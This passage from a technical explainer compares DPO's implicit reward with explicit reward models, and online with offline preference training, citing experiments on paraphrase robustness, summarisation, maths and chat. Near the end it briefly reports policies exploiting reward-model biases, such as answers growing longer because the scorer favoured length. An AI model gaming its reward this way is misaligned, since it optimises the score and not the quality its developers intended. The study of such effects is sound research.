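The explicit model is more accurate in all four versions of UltraFeedback, but these figures support the token explanation less directly than they seem to. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount for both, 6.5 points for the explicit model and 6.7 for the implicit reward, and translation lowered the explicit model's accuracy more. The implicit reward was less accurate even on the original test set. The team argues that this set already changes the wording, since its answers make similar points to the training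 answers in different words. That is reasonable, but it means the comparison has no condition in which the wording is unchanged.

In a second, more convincing experiment, both scorers were trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH and reached 97% accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which cover the same subject in different wording, the explicit model scored 98.8%, while the implicit reward scored 51.5%, hardly better than guessing.

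The team also tested other explanations for why the implicit reward falls behind the explicit one. One is that the implicit reward draws on hidden representations from the middle of an answer, before its meaning is complete, but an explicit model that averaged all of those representations behaved like the ordinary explicit model. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close the gap either. The gap also doesn't arise because the implicit reward's model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, since in a graph puzzle it recognised correct solutions almost perfectly without being able to produce any.

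In another variant, a language model was given the prompt and the answer and asked whether the answer was correct, and the probability of the word "Yes" was used as the reward. After training, this scorer reached 71.4% on the original UltraFeedback test answers and 66.7% on the paraphrases, much closer to the explicit model than to the implicit reward. A score based on a token's probability can therefore still work on reworded answers. The problem arises when the score is the sum of the probabilities of the answer's own tokens.

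### Which shifts the two papers tested

Lin and colleagues concluded that the implicit reward does consistently worse than a separate reward model under distribution shift, whereas Razin and colleagues found that it does as well or better when the subject changes. Most of this conflict comes from differences in what each team changed.

| Change between training and test | Tested by | More accurate scorer |
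|---|---|---|
| Another dataset of chat or summaries | Lin and colleagues | Explicit, in over 90% of comparisons |
| Reddit posts to news articles | Lin and colleagues | Explicit |
| Same prompts, answers from another model | Lin and colleagues | Explicit |
| Same answers, paraphrased or translated | Razin and colleagues | Explicit, in most comparisons |
| Chat to mathematics or code | Razin and colleagues | Implicit or level |
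| Chat to RewardBench's reasoning tasks | Lin and colleagues | Depends on the training data |

The main experiments of Lin and colleagues use only everyday English prose. A scorer trained on one chat dataset and tested on another mostly has to make familiar kinds of judgement about new wording. In that case, the token explanation predicts that the explicit model will do better.

The last row of the table is harder to explain. With Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward scored higher than the explicit model on RewardBench's reasoning tasks (73.6% against 62.0%). With UltraFeedback as the training data instead, the explicit model scored higher (83.0% against 71.7%). Razin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback, but they found that the implicit reward scored higher on RewardBench's mathematics and code tasks. The implicit reward's scores are broadly similar in the two papers,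 but the explicit model's scores are much lower in Razin and colleagues' later paper, at 51.3% for mathematics and 75.4% for code.

The amount of training data may be the reason. Lin and colleagues used roughly 100,000 samples from UltraFeedback, against 2,000 in the later paper. The new linear head has to learn everything from the preference pairs, and 2,000 pairs about chat may not be enough to find weights that also work for mathematics. The two papers also used different starting models, and neither varied the amount of data, so this is only a guess. Lin and colleagues say that reasoning needs further investigation.

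The implicit reward's success in mathematics is also odd, because it scored 73.7% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs after training on chat but 51.5% on the same pairs after training on mathematics. If the first score reflected an ability to check mathematics, training on mathematics should not have wiped it out. The chat-trained scorer may have picked up on something else that separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones in that test, such as length or style. Razin and colleagues leave open whether the implicit reward is reliably better on some subjects, and this one result is not enough reason to choose it for mathematics.

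The evidence favours the explicit reward model for scoring a policy's new answers to familiar kinds of prompts. Suppose labellers preferred an answer that gives the new tax threshold as "13,000". The policy may later write "thirteen thousand pounds" or put the figure in a table. An explicit model is more likely to apply the labellers' preference to those versions.

### Later comparisons and attempts at a fix

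The explicit model's advantage also shows up in newer models. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether scorers can match an answer's style to what the user wants. Each item has four answers to the same underlying question, and prompts that make one of them the right choice. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for the short formal answer, while a request for a talk to teenagers calls for the long casual one. The explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family scored the right answer higher in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for the DPO-trained model with the same 8-billion-parameter backbone and 50% for random guessing. The study compared existing public models and did not train the two scorers under matched conditions, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. Explicit models are not especially good at the task either, as the best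 of the 24 scorers in the study reached only 70%.

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for caution about explicit models. It audited 26 scorers, most of them explicit, by altering chat prompts and answers and measuring how far each scorer's confidence in the preferred answer fell. Swapping words for synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 scorers, and translation did the same for 22. Zang and colleagues suspect that many reward models rely more on matching words than on meaning, a weakness that Razin and colleagues attribute mainly to the implicit reward.

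One DPO-trained model in the audit, tulu-2-dpo-13b, lost no significant confidence under any of the ten alterations. This doesn't necessarily contradict the explicit model's advantage, because the audit measures how much confidence a scorer loses, not how often it is right. A scorer that is often wrong can pass if it is equally wrong after the wording changes. The audit also doesn't control for training data or starting model, so it can't isolate the effect of the linear head. It mainly shows that the explicit model's advantage with new wording is relative. In the UltraFeedback experiment, too, the explicit model fell from 75% to 69% when GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers.

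Some researchers would rather repair the implicit reward than replace it, because it is a sum over tokens and can in principle show which step of a long solution went wrong, which a single final score cannot. But the training loss depends only on the total. If a correct solution has three steps and a total reward of 0.6, the steps could score 0.2 each, or 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1, and the loss would be the same. *Se-DPO* tracked the token scores during a training run and found that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards early on were often not the ones with the largest rewards at the end. Its method learns during training how much credit each token should get.

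In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) change what the sum is trained to predict. An automatic checker first marks each complete solution as right or wrong. Their method then trains the average log ratio up to each point in the solution to predict that mark. A step's score is the change in the running total over that step. The method uses the average for training because the total tends to grow with length, which would otherwise affect the prediction.

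ProcessBench is a benchmark for finding errors in the steps of mathematical solutions, and its solutions are formatted differently from the training data. On this benchmark, with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the new method had an F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, of 39.1, compared with 27.8 for the ordinary DPO reward and 25.4 for an earlier implicit reward trained on right-or-wrong marks. Using the new reward instead of the DPO reward in GRPO training raised the policy's average score on reasoning problems from 14.0 to 16.3.

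Gao and colleagues conclude that the log ratio itself is not the problem. Their results partly support this, since they kept the log ratio and changed only what it was trained to predict. But these figures compare implicit rewards with one another, and the method hasn't been tried on the synonym test, where the implicit reward got 98% of the pairs wrong. The method also needs an automatic checker, which is available for math problems with known answers but not for most of the questions on which developers collect human preferences.

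## Whether a reward model can add information to the preference data

An explicit reward model is often more accurate on new answers than DPO's implicit reward, even when both learn from the same preference pairs. Policies trained against a separate reward model also tend to beat policies trained directly with DPO. This is puzzling, because everything the reward model has learned about people's preferences came from those pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examined six explanations for this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

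### Why the detour shouldn't help

The argument has four steps:

1. The labelled pairs hold all the information about people's preferences that the developers have collected.
2. The developers compute the reward model from those pairs.
3. The policy learns from the reward model's scores for answers that the policy itself has written. No person judges these answers.
4. Processing data can't add information about whatever produced the data.

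Step 4 is the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Write P for people's preferences, D for the labelled pairs, r for the reward model and π for the policy trained on its scores. Then

I(P; π) ≤ I(P; r) ≤ I(P; D)

The mutual information I(P; D) measures how much knowing the preference data D reduces uncertainty about people's preferences P. Sampling new answers from the policy adds no information about P, because the random choices involved don't depend on what people prefer. DPO trains on D directly, whereas the classic pipeline first fits a reward model r to D, which may lose some of the information. DPO should therefore do at least as well as the classic pipeline.

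The inequality limits how much information the policy can receive, but not how hard that information is to use. In a Sudoku puzzle with a unique solution, the given cells already determine all the others. Filling in half of the empty cells therefore adds no information, but it makes the rest much easier to solve. Similarly, a reward model could help a policy learn without adding information to the preference data.

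The labels themselves contain little information. A label that picks one of two answers carries at most one bit, and it carries a full bit only if both answers were equally likely to be picked. A dataset of 60,000 labels therefore carries at most 60,000 bits, or 7.5 kilobytes, about as much as three pages of plain text. Noise reduces this further. If labellers pick the better answer 75% of the time, each label carries roughly 0.19 bits about which answer is better, and all 60,000 carry about 1.4 kilobytes.

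The text of the answers carries far more information than the labels. If each of the 120,000 answers has 1,000 characters and each character compresses to one bit, the text comes to 15 megabytes, 2,000 times the limit for the labels. A model can learn facts or ways of explaining things from this text, especially if an expert or a stronger model wrote it. This also seems to favour DPO, which trains the policy on the text directly, while reinforcement learning gives the policy only a score for each of its own answers.

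### When both routes reach the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and the classic pipeline produce exactly the same policy under three assumptions:

- **Matching classes:** the reward model can express exactly the rewards that policies can express through their log-probabilities.
- **Exact optimisation:** each stage of training finds the best possible fit, and there is only one.
- **Realisability:** the policy model can represent the policies that fit the pairs best among all possible policies, both with and without a reference model.

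With β set to 1, the result is

π_DPO = argmax over π of { E[ r̂(x, y) ] − KL( π ‖ π_ref ) } = π_RLHF

where r̂ is the reward model that best fits the pairs. The proof is short. Both methods minimise the same loss over the same set of rewards, so they find the same reward. That reward has one best policy, which DPO has already found. It doesn't matter how many pairs there are or how well they cover the possible answers.

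In practice, the policy and the reward model rarely match this closely. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, while its reward model had 6 billion. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which method performs better when one or both models are too limited, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't express it |
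|---|---|---|
| Policy model can represent the best policy | Equal | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy model can't represent it | Classic pipeline does at least as well | Either can win; equal if the classes match |

The pattern was also tested on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model with a dataset about safe answers. The classic pipeline did better than DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen. DPO did better when, instead, only the reward model's last block and linear head were trained. A reward model can therefore help or be a bottleneck, depending on whether it or the policy is more limited.

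### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues then tried to reproduce the conditions of their theorem. They trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,900 human-labelled pairs. They used DPO for all training, so differences between algorithms couldn't explain the results.

In the offline condition, the researchers ran DPO on the human-labelled pairs. In the online condition, they first trained an explicit reward model on the same pairs, using the same starting model with one extra linear layer. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model scored them. The researchers paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring summaries of each post and ran DPO on these new pairs, without any human judgments of the new summaries. They sampled the summaries once, before that round of training, so this condition was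 less fully online than PPO.

The theorem predicts a tie, but GPT-4o favoured the online policies when it compared summaries of 600 posts. The online policy's win rate stayed 10 to 12 percentage points higher across different fractions of the preference data, and a second pass over the original pairs didn't close the gap. An online round also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO. The improvement showed up even in the training objective, which doesn't involve GPT-4o, so offline DPO had evidently not found the best available policy.

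The team doubted that any of five explanations could account for the whole gap.

| Proposed explanation | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| New answers are valuable in themselves | Their labels come from a reward model that learned from the old pairs |
| Offline DPO doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference model | Both conditions used the same form of regularisation |
| New answers make the best policy easier to find | Nearly tripling the number of posts with new summaries barely raised the win rate |
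| Reward models make better use of varied data | An online round still improved the DPO policy when all the original answers came from one model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They were also more accurate on familiar data, which still needs explaining |

The objection to new answers is one of the weaker doubts. It mainly repeats the information argument, but new answers could help without adding information. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers favours solutions close to the original model, so the model forgets less than it does in supervised fine-tuning. They didn't test DPO, but their result shows that the answers used for training can affect which of several solutions a model reaches.

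The regularisation argument is also incomplete. Using the same DPO loss in both conditions doesn't guarantee equal regularisation, because the loss compares the policy with the reference model only on the answers in the data, so the constraint depends on those answers. The team acknowledges that weak regularisation contributes to the gap, and adds that explicit KL penalties in earlier studies narrowed it but didn't close it.

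The test of varied data also gave a mixed result. When the starting model wrote all the original summaries and GPT-4o labelled them, an online run from that model only roughly matched offline DPO. Online training did better only in the extra round after offline DPO.

### When judging is simpler than producing

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the *generation-verification gap*, the idea that for many tasks recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, a model that scores routes has to learn only that a route that reaches the exit without passing through a wall beats any other, while a policy that walks the maze has to learn which way to turn at every point.

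Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones. If a simple scoring rule explains the labels, a reward model can find it from relatively few pairs, even if the model has nearly as many parameters as the policy. Reinforcement learning then has to find a policy that is best under that rule, while DPO searches among all the policies the model can represent. The pairs contain the same information either way, but the classic pipeline has fewer candidate policies to choose from.

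Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would reach the same policy if developers could restrict it to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, again assuming that the models can represent the solutions. They know of no practical way to impose this restriction other than training the reward model first.

DPO also learns a reward, so it isn't obvious why it can't learn the same simple rule. The difficulty is that its reward is spread over the tokens, and the policy has to choose each token before the answer is complete. Shi and colleagues write the best policy's choice of the next token as

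π*(token | text so far) ∝ π_ref(token | text so far) · exp( q*(token) / β )

For the last token, q* is the reward of the finished answer. For an earlier token, it is a kind of average of the rewards of all the answers the reference model might go on to write, with higher rewards weighted more heavily. In the maze, q* measures how promising each turn is, given how the walker usually behaves afterwards. An explicit reward model has to learn only the reward, while a DPO policy has to learn q* at every token.

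Shi and colleagues give an example in which an explicit reward model needs less data than DPO. Answers have two tokens, each token has d features, and only k of the first token's features affect the reward. With n labelled pairs, the explicit model's error scales as k log d / n, and DPO's as d / n. If k is 50 and d is 1,000, k log d is about 345. Ignoring constants, the explicit model then needs roughly a third as many pairs as DPO for the same accuracy.

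This advantage depends on an estimator designed to use only a few features. For a version that is practical to compute, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error falls at least as fast as the square root of k log d / n, which is too weak to establish the same advantage over DPO. Razin and colleagues object that the example uses an unusual reward model and a method tailored to the reward it has to find. In a small experiment with ordinary training, though, Shi and colleagues found that the explicit model outperformed the implicit reward as they cut the data from 9,000 pairs towards 1,000.

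*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) uses an earlier theorem that gives a similar result for imitation. Given n varied expert demonstrations, the error of a model that imitates the experts shrinks as the square root of 1/n, while the error of a model that learns to score actions shrinks as 1/n. A hundred times as much data would therefore cut the first error by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. Preference pairs are a different kind of data, so the theorem supports the general idea more than the specific claim about DPO.

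If the generation-verification gap explains the online advantage, the advantage should disappear when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing one about as simple as judging one. The online policy's win rate was then at most about 1 point higher than the offline policy's. They next went back to full summaries but replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a summary's words match those of a particular human-written summary. A scorer would have to know that summary to apply this measure well, and a model that knew it could copy it. The online round brought no improvement. There was still room to improve, since a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

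These results support the theory because the team predicted them, but they have other possible explanations. A reward model may be bad at predicting ROUGE-L, and its rankings would then be of little use under any theory. Two-word summaries can't differ as much in quality, and GPT-4o rather than people supplied those labels.

When picking the best of several summaries, reward models much smaller than the policy did about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, which is separate evidence that judging summaries is simple. However, the theory also predicts that the online advantage will vanish with enough data, and the gap of 10 to 12 points showed no sign of shrinking. The team suggests that learning to write summaries directly from preferences would take far more pairs than were available. This is possible, but the experiment doesn't confirm it.

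### A model that recognises answers it can't produce

Razin and colleagues prove that a DPO model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them, so a need to learn both doesn't explain why its implicit reward is less accurate. They take the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β), and rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. The implicit reward of every correct answer is then exactly δ higher than that of every incorrect answer, so it ranks every such pair correctly.

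The policy may still almost never write a correct answer. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, e^(δ/β) is about 148, so if the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the new policy solves it about once in seven million.

They tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but no one knows a fast method for finding one in every large network. The team trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a correct route as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward had an accuracy of 0.993, slightly better than the explicit model's 0.980. The team then had the language model behind the implicit reward write one route for each of the 1,200 networks, and none was correct. Zero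 successes in 1,200 attempts is compatible with a success rate of at most about 0.25%, so the model clearly hadn't learned to find these routes reliably.

The experiment refutes the general claim that an implicit reward must be inaccurate when good answers are hard to produce. It also weakens one part of Swamy and colleagues' account. They found that explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones on held-out summaries, and attributed this to the implicit reward having to learn something more complicated. The implicit reward's sensitivity to exact wording could explain the same result.

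The theorem proves that an accurate implicit reward can exist alongside a poor generator, but not that training will find one from a given number of pairs. Training did find one in the experiment, which used a synthetic task with 1,000 examples. These results don't show that implicit rewards need no more data.

The experiment by Razin and colleagues also doesn't refute the claim that reinforcement learning against a reward model gives a better policy than DPO. They say that a generation-verification gap may still explain differences between policies. Their experiment is an example of such a gap, since a model that judged routes with 99.3% accuracy generated no correct ones. But they didn't train a policy against either scorer, so the experiment doesn't show that the classic pipeline would have done better.

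In the theoretical example, reinforcement learning would not have raised the success rate. The policy in the proof is exactly the one that maximises the standard objective when correct answers have a reward of δ and incorrect answers a reward of zero. Reinforcement learning with the same reward and the same β would aim for the same policy, which succeeds one time in seven million. The KL penalty keeps that policy close to a reference model that almost never succeeds. Getting more correct answers would require a larger reward or a smaller β, whichever method the developers used.

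### Where new information can enter

The information argument holds only if all of the reward model's information comes from the preference pairs and the policy's starting model. Developers often break this condition, sometimes deliberately.

Developers may build the reward model from a larger language model than the policy, or from one trained on medical texts. Such a reward model may recognise a wrong dose that the policy would miss, because its scores draw on its own pretraining as well as the labels. In the summarisation experiments, however, reward models much larger than the policy picked summaries no better than reward models of the same size as the policy. That makes sense for summarisation, where the post contains most of what a judge needs to know, but it may not hold for medical questions.

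Developers can also pay for new judgements. Each new label choosing between two answers adds at most one bit of information, and less if the reward model could already predict it. If the model correctly gives one answer a 95% chance of being chosen, the label adds only about 0.29 bits on average. If it gives each answer a 50% chance, the label adds a full bit. New labels are therefore most informative on pairs whose labels the current reward model can't predict, although some of those labels are hard to predict because people disagree about the answers.

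A scorer can also consult outside sources, so it can reward an answer that gives the new tax threshold even if every label predates the change. Rewards that a model derives from its own confidence don't draw on outside sources. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that such rewards generally can't outperform rewards based on true correctness unless the model already assigns enough probability to good answers.

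A weaker model can usefully judge a stronger one when it has outside information. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a policy to fix software bugs, using scores from a language-model judge that was given information about the correct solution. The judge itself solved 43% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The policy solved 48% before training with the judge's scores and 50.6% after.

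## Judging new answers during training

In the summarisation experiments of Swamy and colleagues, the policy generated its new answers only once, before the online round began. Developers can also have the policy generate new answers throughout training, and they can collect new judgements and retrain the scorer. Most published experiments renew only the answers, because this takes computing time, while new judgements usually take human time.

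### How stored answers lose relevance

Suppose a stored pair trains the policy to prefer the right tax threshold to a wrong one. DPO's updates on the pair shrink as the margin grows, and at a margin of 3 the pair has about a tenth of its original effect. By then the policy may have developed a new fault, such as adding three paragraphs of disclaimers to every answer about tax. If no stored pair contains that fault, more passes through the data will correct it only by accident.

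*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates two sources of this distribution shift. The stored answers may come from a different model, so they differ from the policy's own answers from the start. The policy then changes during training, which widens the difference. Supervised fine-tuning on the stored answers reduces the initial difference, but it can't prevent the difference that develops during training.

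In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of judging new answers during training. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human judges and used it to relabel four public datasets. The offline policies learned directly from the relabelled pairs. For the online policies, the team trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs, froze it, and used it to judge new answers at every step. Both groups used the IPO loss, and most policies had 770 million parameters. At the same KL divergence from the reference model, the online policies generally performed better, and their peak performance was higher on all four datasets.

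To find out why, Tang and colleagues saved every answer and label from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on them. Although this policy was trained on the same data as the online one, it did little better than ordinary offline training on most datasets. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that answers can be slightly out of date without hurting training.

Using better answers didn't make offline training match online training either. When both answers in each stored pair came from a fully trained online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the starting model. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better. A policy seems to learn little from an excellent answer if it would almost never generate anything similar.

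How much the order of the data matters depends partly on the loss. When the team fine-tuned the policy on the better answer in each pair and ignored the worse one, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. The experiments used a simulated judge and fairly old models, although the gap persisted in policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters.

### The online DPO loop

Online DPO replaces the stored pairs with pairs that the policy generates as it trains. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, a scorer picks the best and the worst, and a DPO step on that pair updates the policy. The updated policy then answers the next prompt.

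If four answers score 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.1, the training loop pairs the first with the last and discards the other two. As the policy stops making its worst mistake, the lowest-scoring answer will start to contain a different mistake, and training will then target that one.

For maths problems with known answers, a program that checks answers can replace the reward model. The loop then picks one correct and one incorrect solution at random. If the solutions are all correct or all incorrect, the loop skips the problem because there is no pair to learn from.

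### New answers and a frozen judge

Guo and colleagues ran the loop with two answers per prompt and used PaLM 2-L, a language model much larger than the policy, as the judge. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the order affects its choice. Human raters then compared the online policy with one trained on stored human preferences through offline DPO.

| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
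|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpful answers | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmless answers | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

The age of the answers may not fully explain these large differences, because the online policy also learned from a much larger model's judgements. On the summary task, new answers helped only when the judge was good enough. The online policy won 82.1% of comparisons against offline DPO with the large judge, 46.7% with a small one and 35.8% with the smallest, which was the same size as the policy. Gemini Pro, another language model, decided these comparisons. Human raters saw less difference between the online policy with the smallest judge, which they scored 3.41 out of 5, and the offline policy, which they scored 3.46.

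Guo and colleagues also tried online DPO with an ordinary frozen reward model. The resulting policy won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained using PaLM 2-L as the judge. They take this as support for their view that a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. But PaLM 2-L's weights were frozen too, so the result could equally reflect PaLM 2-L being a better judge from the start.

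Developers can change what a frozen judge favours by editing its instructions, whereas a reward model would need new labels and retraining to make the same change. When Guo and colleagues asked their judge to favour helpful and very short answers, the policy's average answer fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. Human ratings of quality also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26, only just above the starting model's 3.19.

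People could in principle replace the judge, but training needs a great many judgements. Guo and colleagues saw the policy's behaviour change after about 2,000 training steps, which used about 256,000 samples. If a person took one minute to judge each sample, the work would take about 4,300 hours, or roughly two years of full-time labour.

### How often the policy needs to write new answers

Writing answers is slow, and a fully online run has to wait for new ones before every update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* tests how much of this waiting is necessary. The team, at Meta and New York University, keeps two copies of the policy, one that learns and one that writes the answers. Every *s* updates, the writing copy receives the learning copy's latest weights. If *s* is 1, training is fully online. If the writing copy never receives new weights, training is offline,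 and all the answers come from the starting model. The team calls the schedules in between semi-online.

All the runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The scorer stayed fixed under every schedule, so this comparison, unlike Guo and colleagues', varies the age of the answers without changing the scorer. For mathematics, the scorer was a program that checked the final answer. The scores below are the percentages of problems solved in two benchmarks of competition problems, MATH500 and AMC23, and in a held-out part of the training collection, NuminaMath.

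| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Refreshing the answer-writing copy of the model every 100 updates gave at least 90% of online DPO's improvement over offline DPO on all three tests. The differences among the last four rows are too small to rank them, because the standard errors are over 1 point on MATH500 and 4 to 5 points on AMC23, and these don't include variation between training runs.

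For chat, the team took 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and used a public reward model, Athene-RM-8B, as the frozen scorer. They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2, with its length adjustment, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the answers on each benchmark.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
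|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The gap between offline and online training is much wider here. When the writing copy got new weights every ten updates, the policy achieved 93% to 97% of the online improvement on three of the four measures, but only 39% on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. With new weights every five updates, it achieved at least 82% on all four. A run with new weights every 100 updates (s = 100) was too unstable under the chat settings, possibly because training went through the 1,000 prompts about three times with the same version of the writing copy.

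Getting most of the gain required new answers about every 100 updates in mathematics and every five to ten in chat. These intervals come from one 8-billion-parameter model and may not carry over to others, but they fit Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling is harmless. They also affect training efficiency, because the copy of the model that writes answers can produce all the answers for an interval in parallel while the other copy trains.

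The chat scores probably overstate how much the policy improved. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 43.5 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from the same family with almost nine times as many parameters. But the same chat training lowered the policy's MATH500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Its answers also grew longer, which the team attributes to the reward model scoring longer answers higher. A run that mixed chat prompts with maths problems, using a separate scorer for each type, avoided the drop in maths and reached 57.3 on MATH500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

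### When offline training does as well or better

The main counterexample is *CroCo*, whose offline run beat its online run by only about half a point on a set of Danish tests. *CroCo* attributes this to the policy exploiting the reward model's biases under live scoring.

The longer answers in the Meta chat runs look like such exploitation, but *CroCo* doesn't test for it directly. A direct test would check whether the reward kept rising while an independent measure of quality stalled. Another would repeat the online run with a different reward model. The offline labels also contain the reward model's biases, so this explanation holds only if the policy exploits them more when it can keep trying new answers.

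Other aspects of the experiment could explain the result. The offline run chose each pair from 64 answers, while the online run chose from only 16 because of limited computing power. The best of 16 answers tends to be worse than the best of 64. The offline answers also came from the model itself, so online training had little initial distribution shift to remove. Both runs used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, which may have kept the policy close enough to its starting point for the stored answers to remain relevant.

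*CroCo* also cites a theoretical result from Pan and colleagues (2025) that online DPO reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. This is a separate explanation, because such fine-tuning could fall short even with an unbiased reward model. Some of *CroCo*'s other results fit it. Supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring Danish answers raised the average score by 0.1 points, while offline DPO on pairs raised it by 1.0. The online run's scores stayed close to the baseline, more like the fine-tuning result than the DPO one.

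The type of test may matter too. The Danish tests cover reading, grammar, inference and general knowledge, and a reward model trained on chat preferences may provide little useful signal for those skills. In the Meta experiments, online training against such a reward model improved chat scores but lowered mathematics scores. The team didn't report mathematics scores for the offline chat policy, so it isn't clear whether live scoring lowered them more than stored labels would have.

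*CroCo* calls the comparison "suggestive" because it covers one language, one 9-billion-parameter model and one online method. That seems right. The comparison is good evidence that online training doesn't always help, but it can't outweigh the consistent advantage that Tang and colleagues found on four datasets, or the large gaps in the Meta chat runs.

Offline training can also match online training when there are enough labelled pairs. In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 10,000 stored pairs and then, in a single online round, on 10,000 pairs of its own new answers, ranked by a frozen scorer. The online round raised its score on a modified version of Arena-Hard from 12.7 to 14.6. Training on 100,000 stored pairs instead gave 14.9, and slightly better results on a collection of reasoning and knowledge tests. A single online round may therefore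 be a cheap substitute for more labels, but add little for a developer who already has the larger dataset.

### Retraining the scorer

New answers keep the policy's training relevant, but they are harder to score. Tang and colleagues found that their frozen preference model became less accurate during an online run as the policy moved away from the original data. Having the same model label more answers can't fix this, so developers need new judgements of the policy's current answers.

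Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic repeatedly retrained the reward model for an early assistant. Crowdworkers talked to the best current policies and compared their answers. About once a week, the team combined the new comparisons with the older ones, trained new reward models, and used them to train new policies. They call this "iterated online" training, but the reward model did not change within each round.

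The team collected new comparisons mainly because the reward model became unreliable at high scores. Few of the original answers were good enough to earn such scores, so it had little training data in the range the policy was moving toward. The new data filled that range but were harder to judge. The final reward model picked the preferred answer 74% of the time on the original type of data and 67% of the time on answers from the newest policies. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers less varied, so the team deployed several versions at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

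Bai and colleagues then checked whether the improvement came just from having more data. They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies, each using about 44,000 comparisons. The first used only original comparisons. The second used equal parts original comparisons, comparisons of answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and comparisons of answers from the newer policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that judgements of better and more recent answers are more useful for training than the same number of old ones, although the mixture was also more varied.

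*Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar cycle for Meta's chat models. The team collected human comparisons in weekly batches and used the latest model to write the answers, so that the reward model would stay accurate on that model's outputs. In total, they collected about 1.4 million comparisons and trained five successive versions of the policy.

The third version was trained only on answers from the second, and it became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. The team fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. Recent answers are the most relevant for correcting current faults, but a policy trained only on them can lose skills it had already learned.

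These accounts describe practice in 2022 and 2023, and leading developers may work differently now. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested whether a few expert judgements can keep a scorer useful. Claude Opus, a strong model, played the expert and wrote detailed feedback and scores for short stories by Qwen3-8B and research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. A scorer built from the same model as the policy learned to imitate the expert, then supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. Every 250 to 800 steps, the expert graded a new batch of the policy's answers, and the team retrained the scorer on them.

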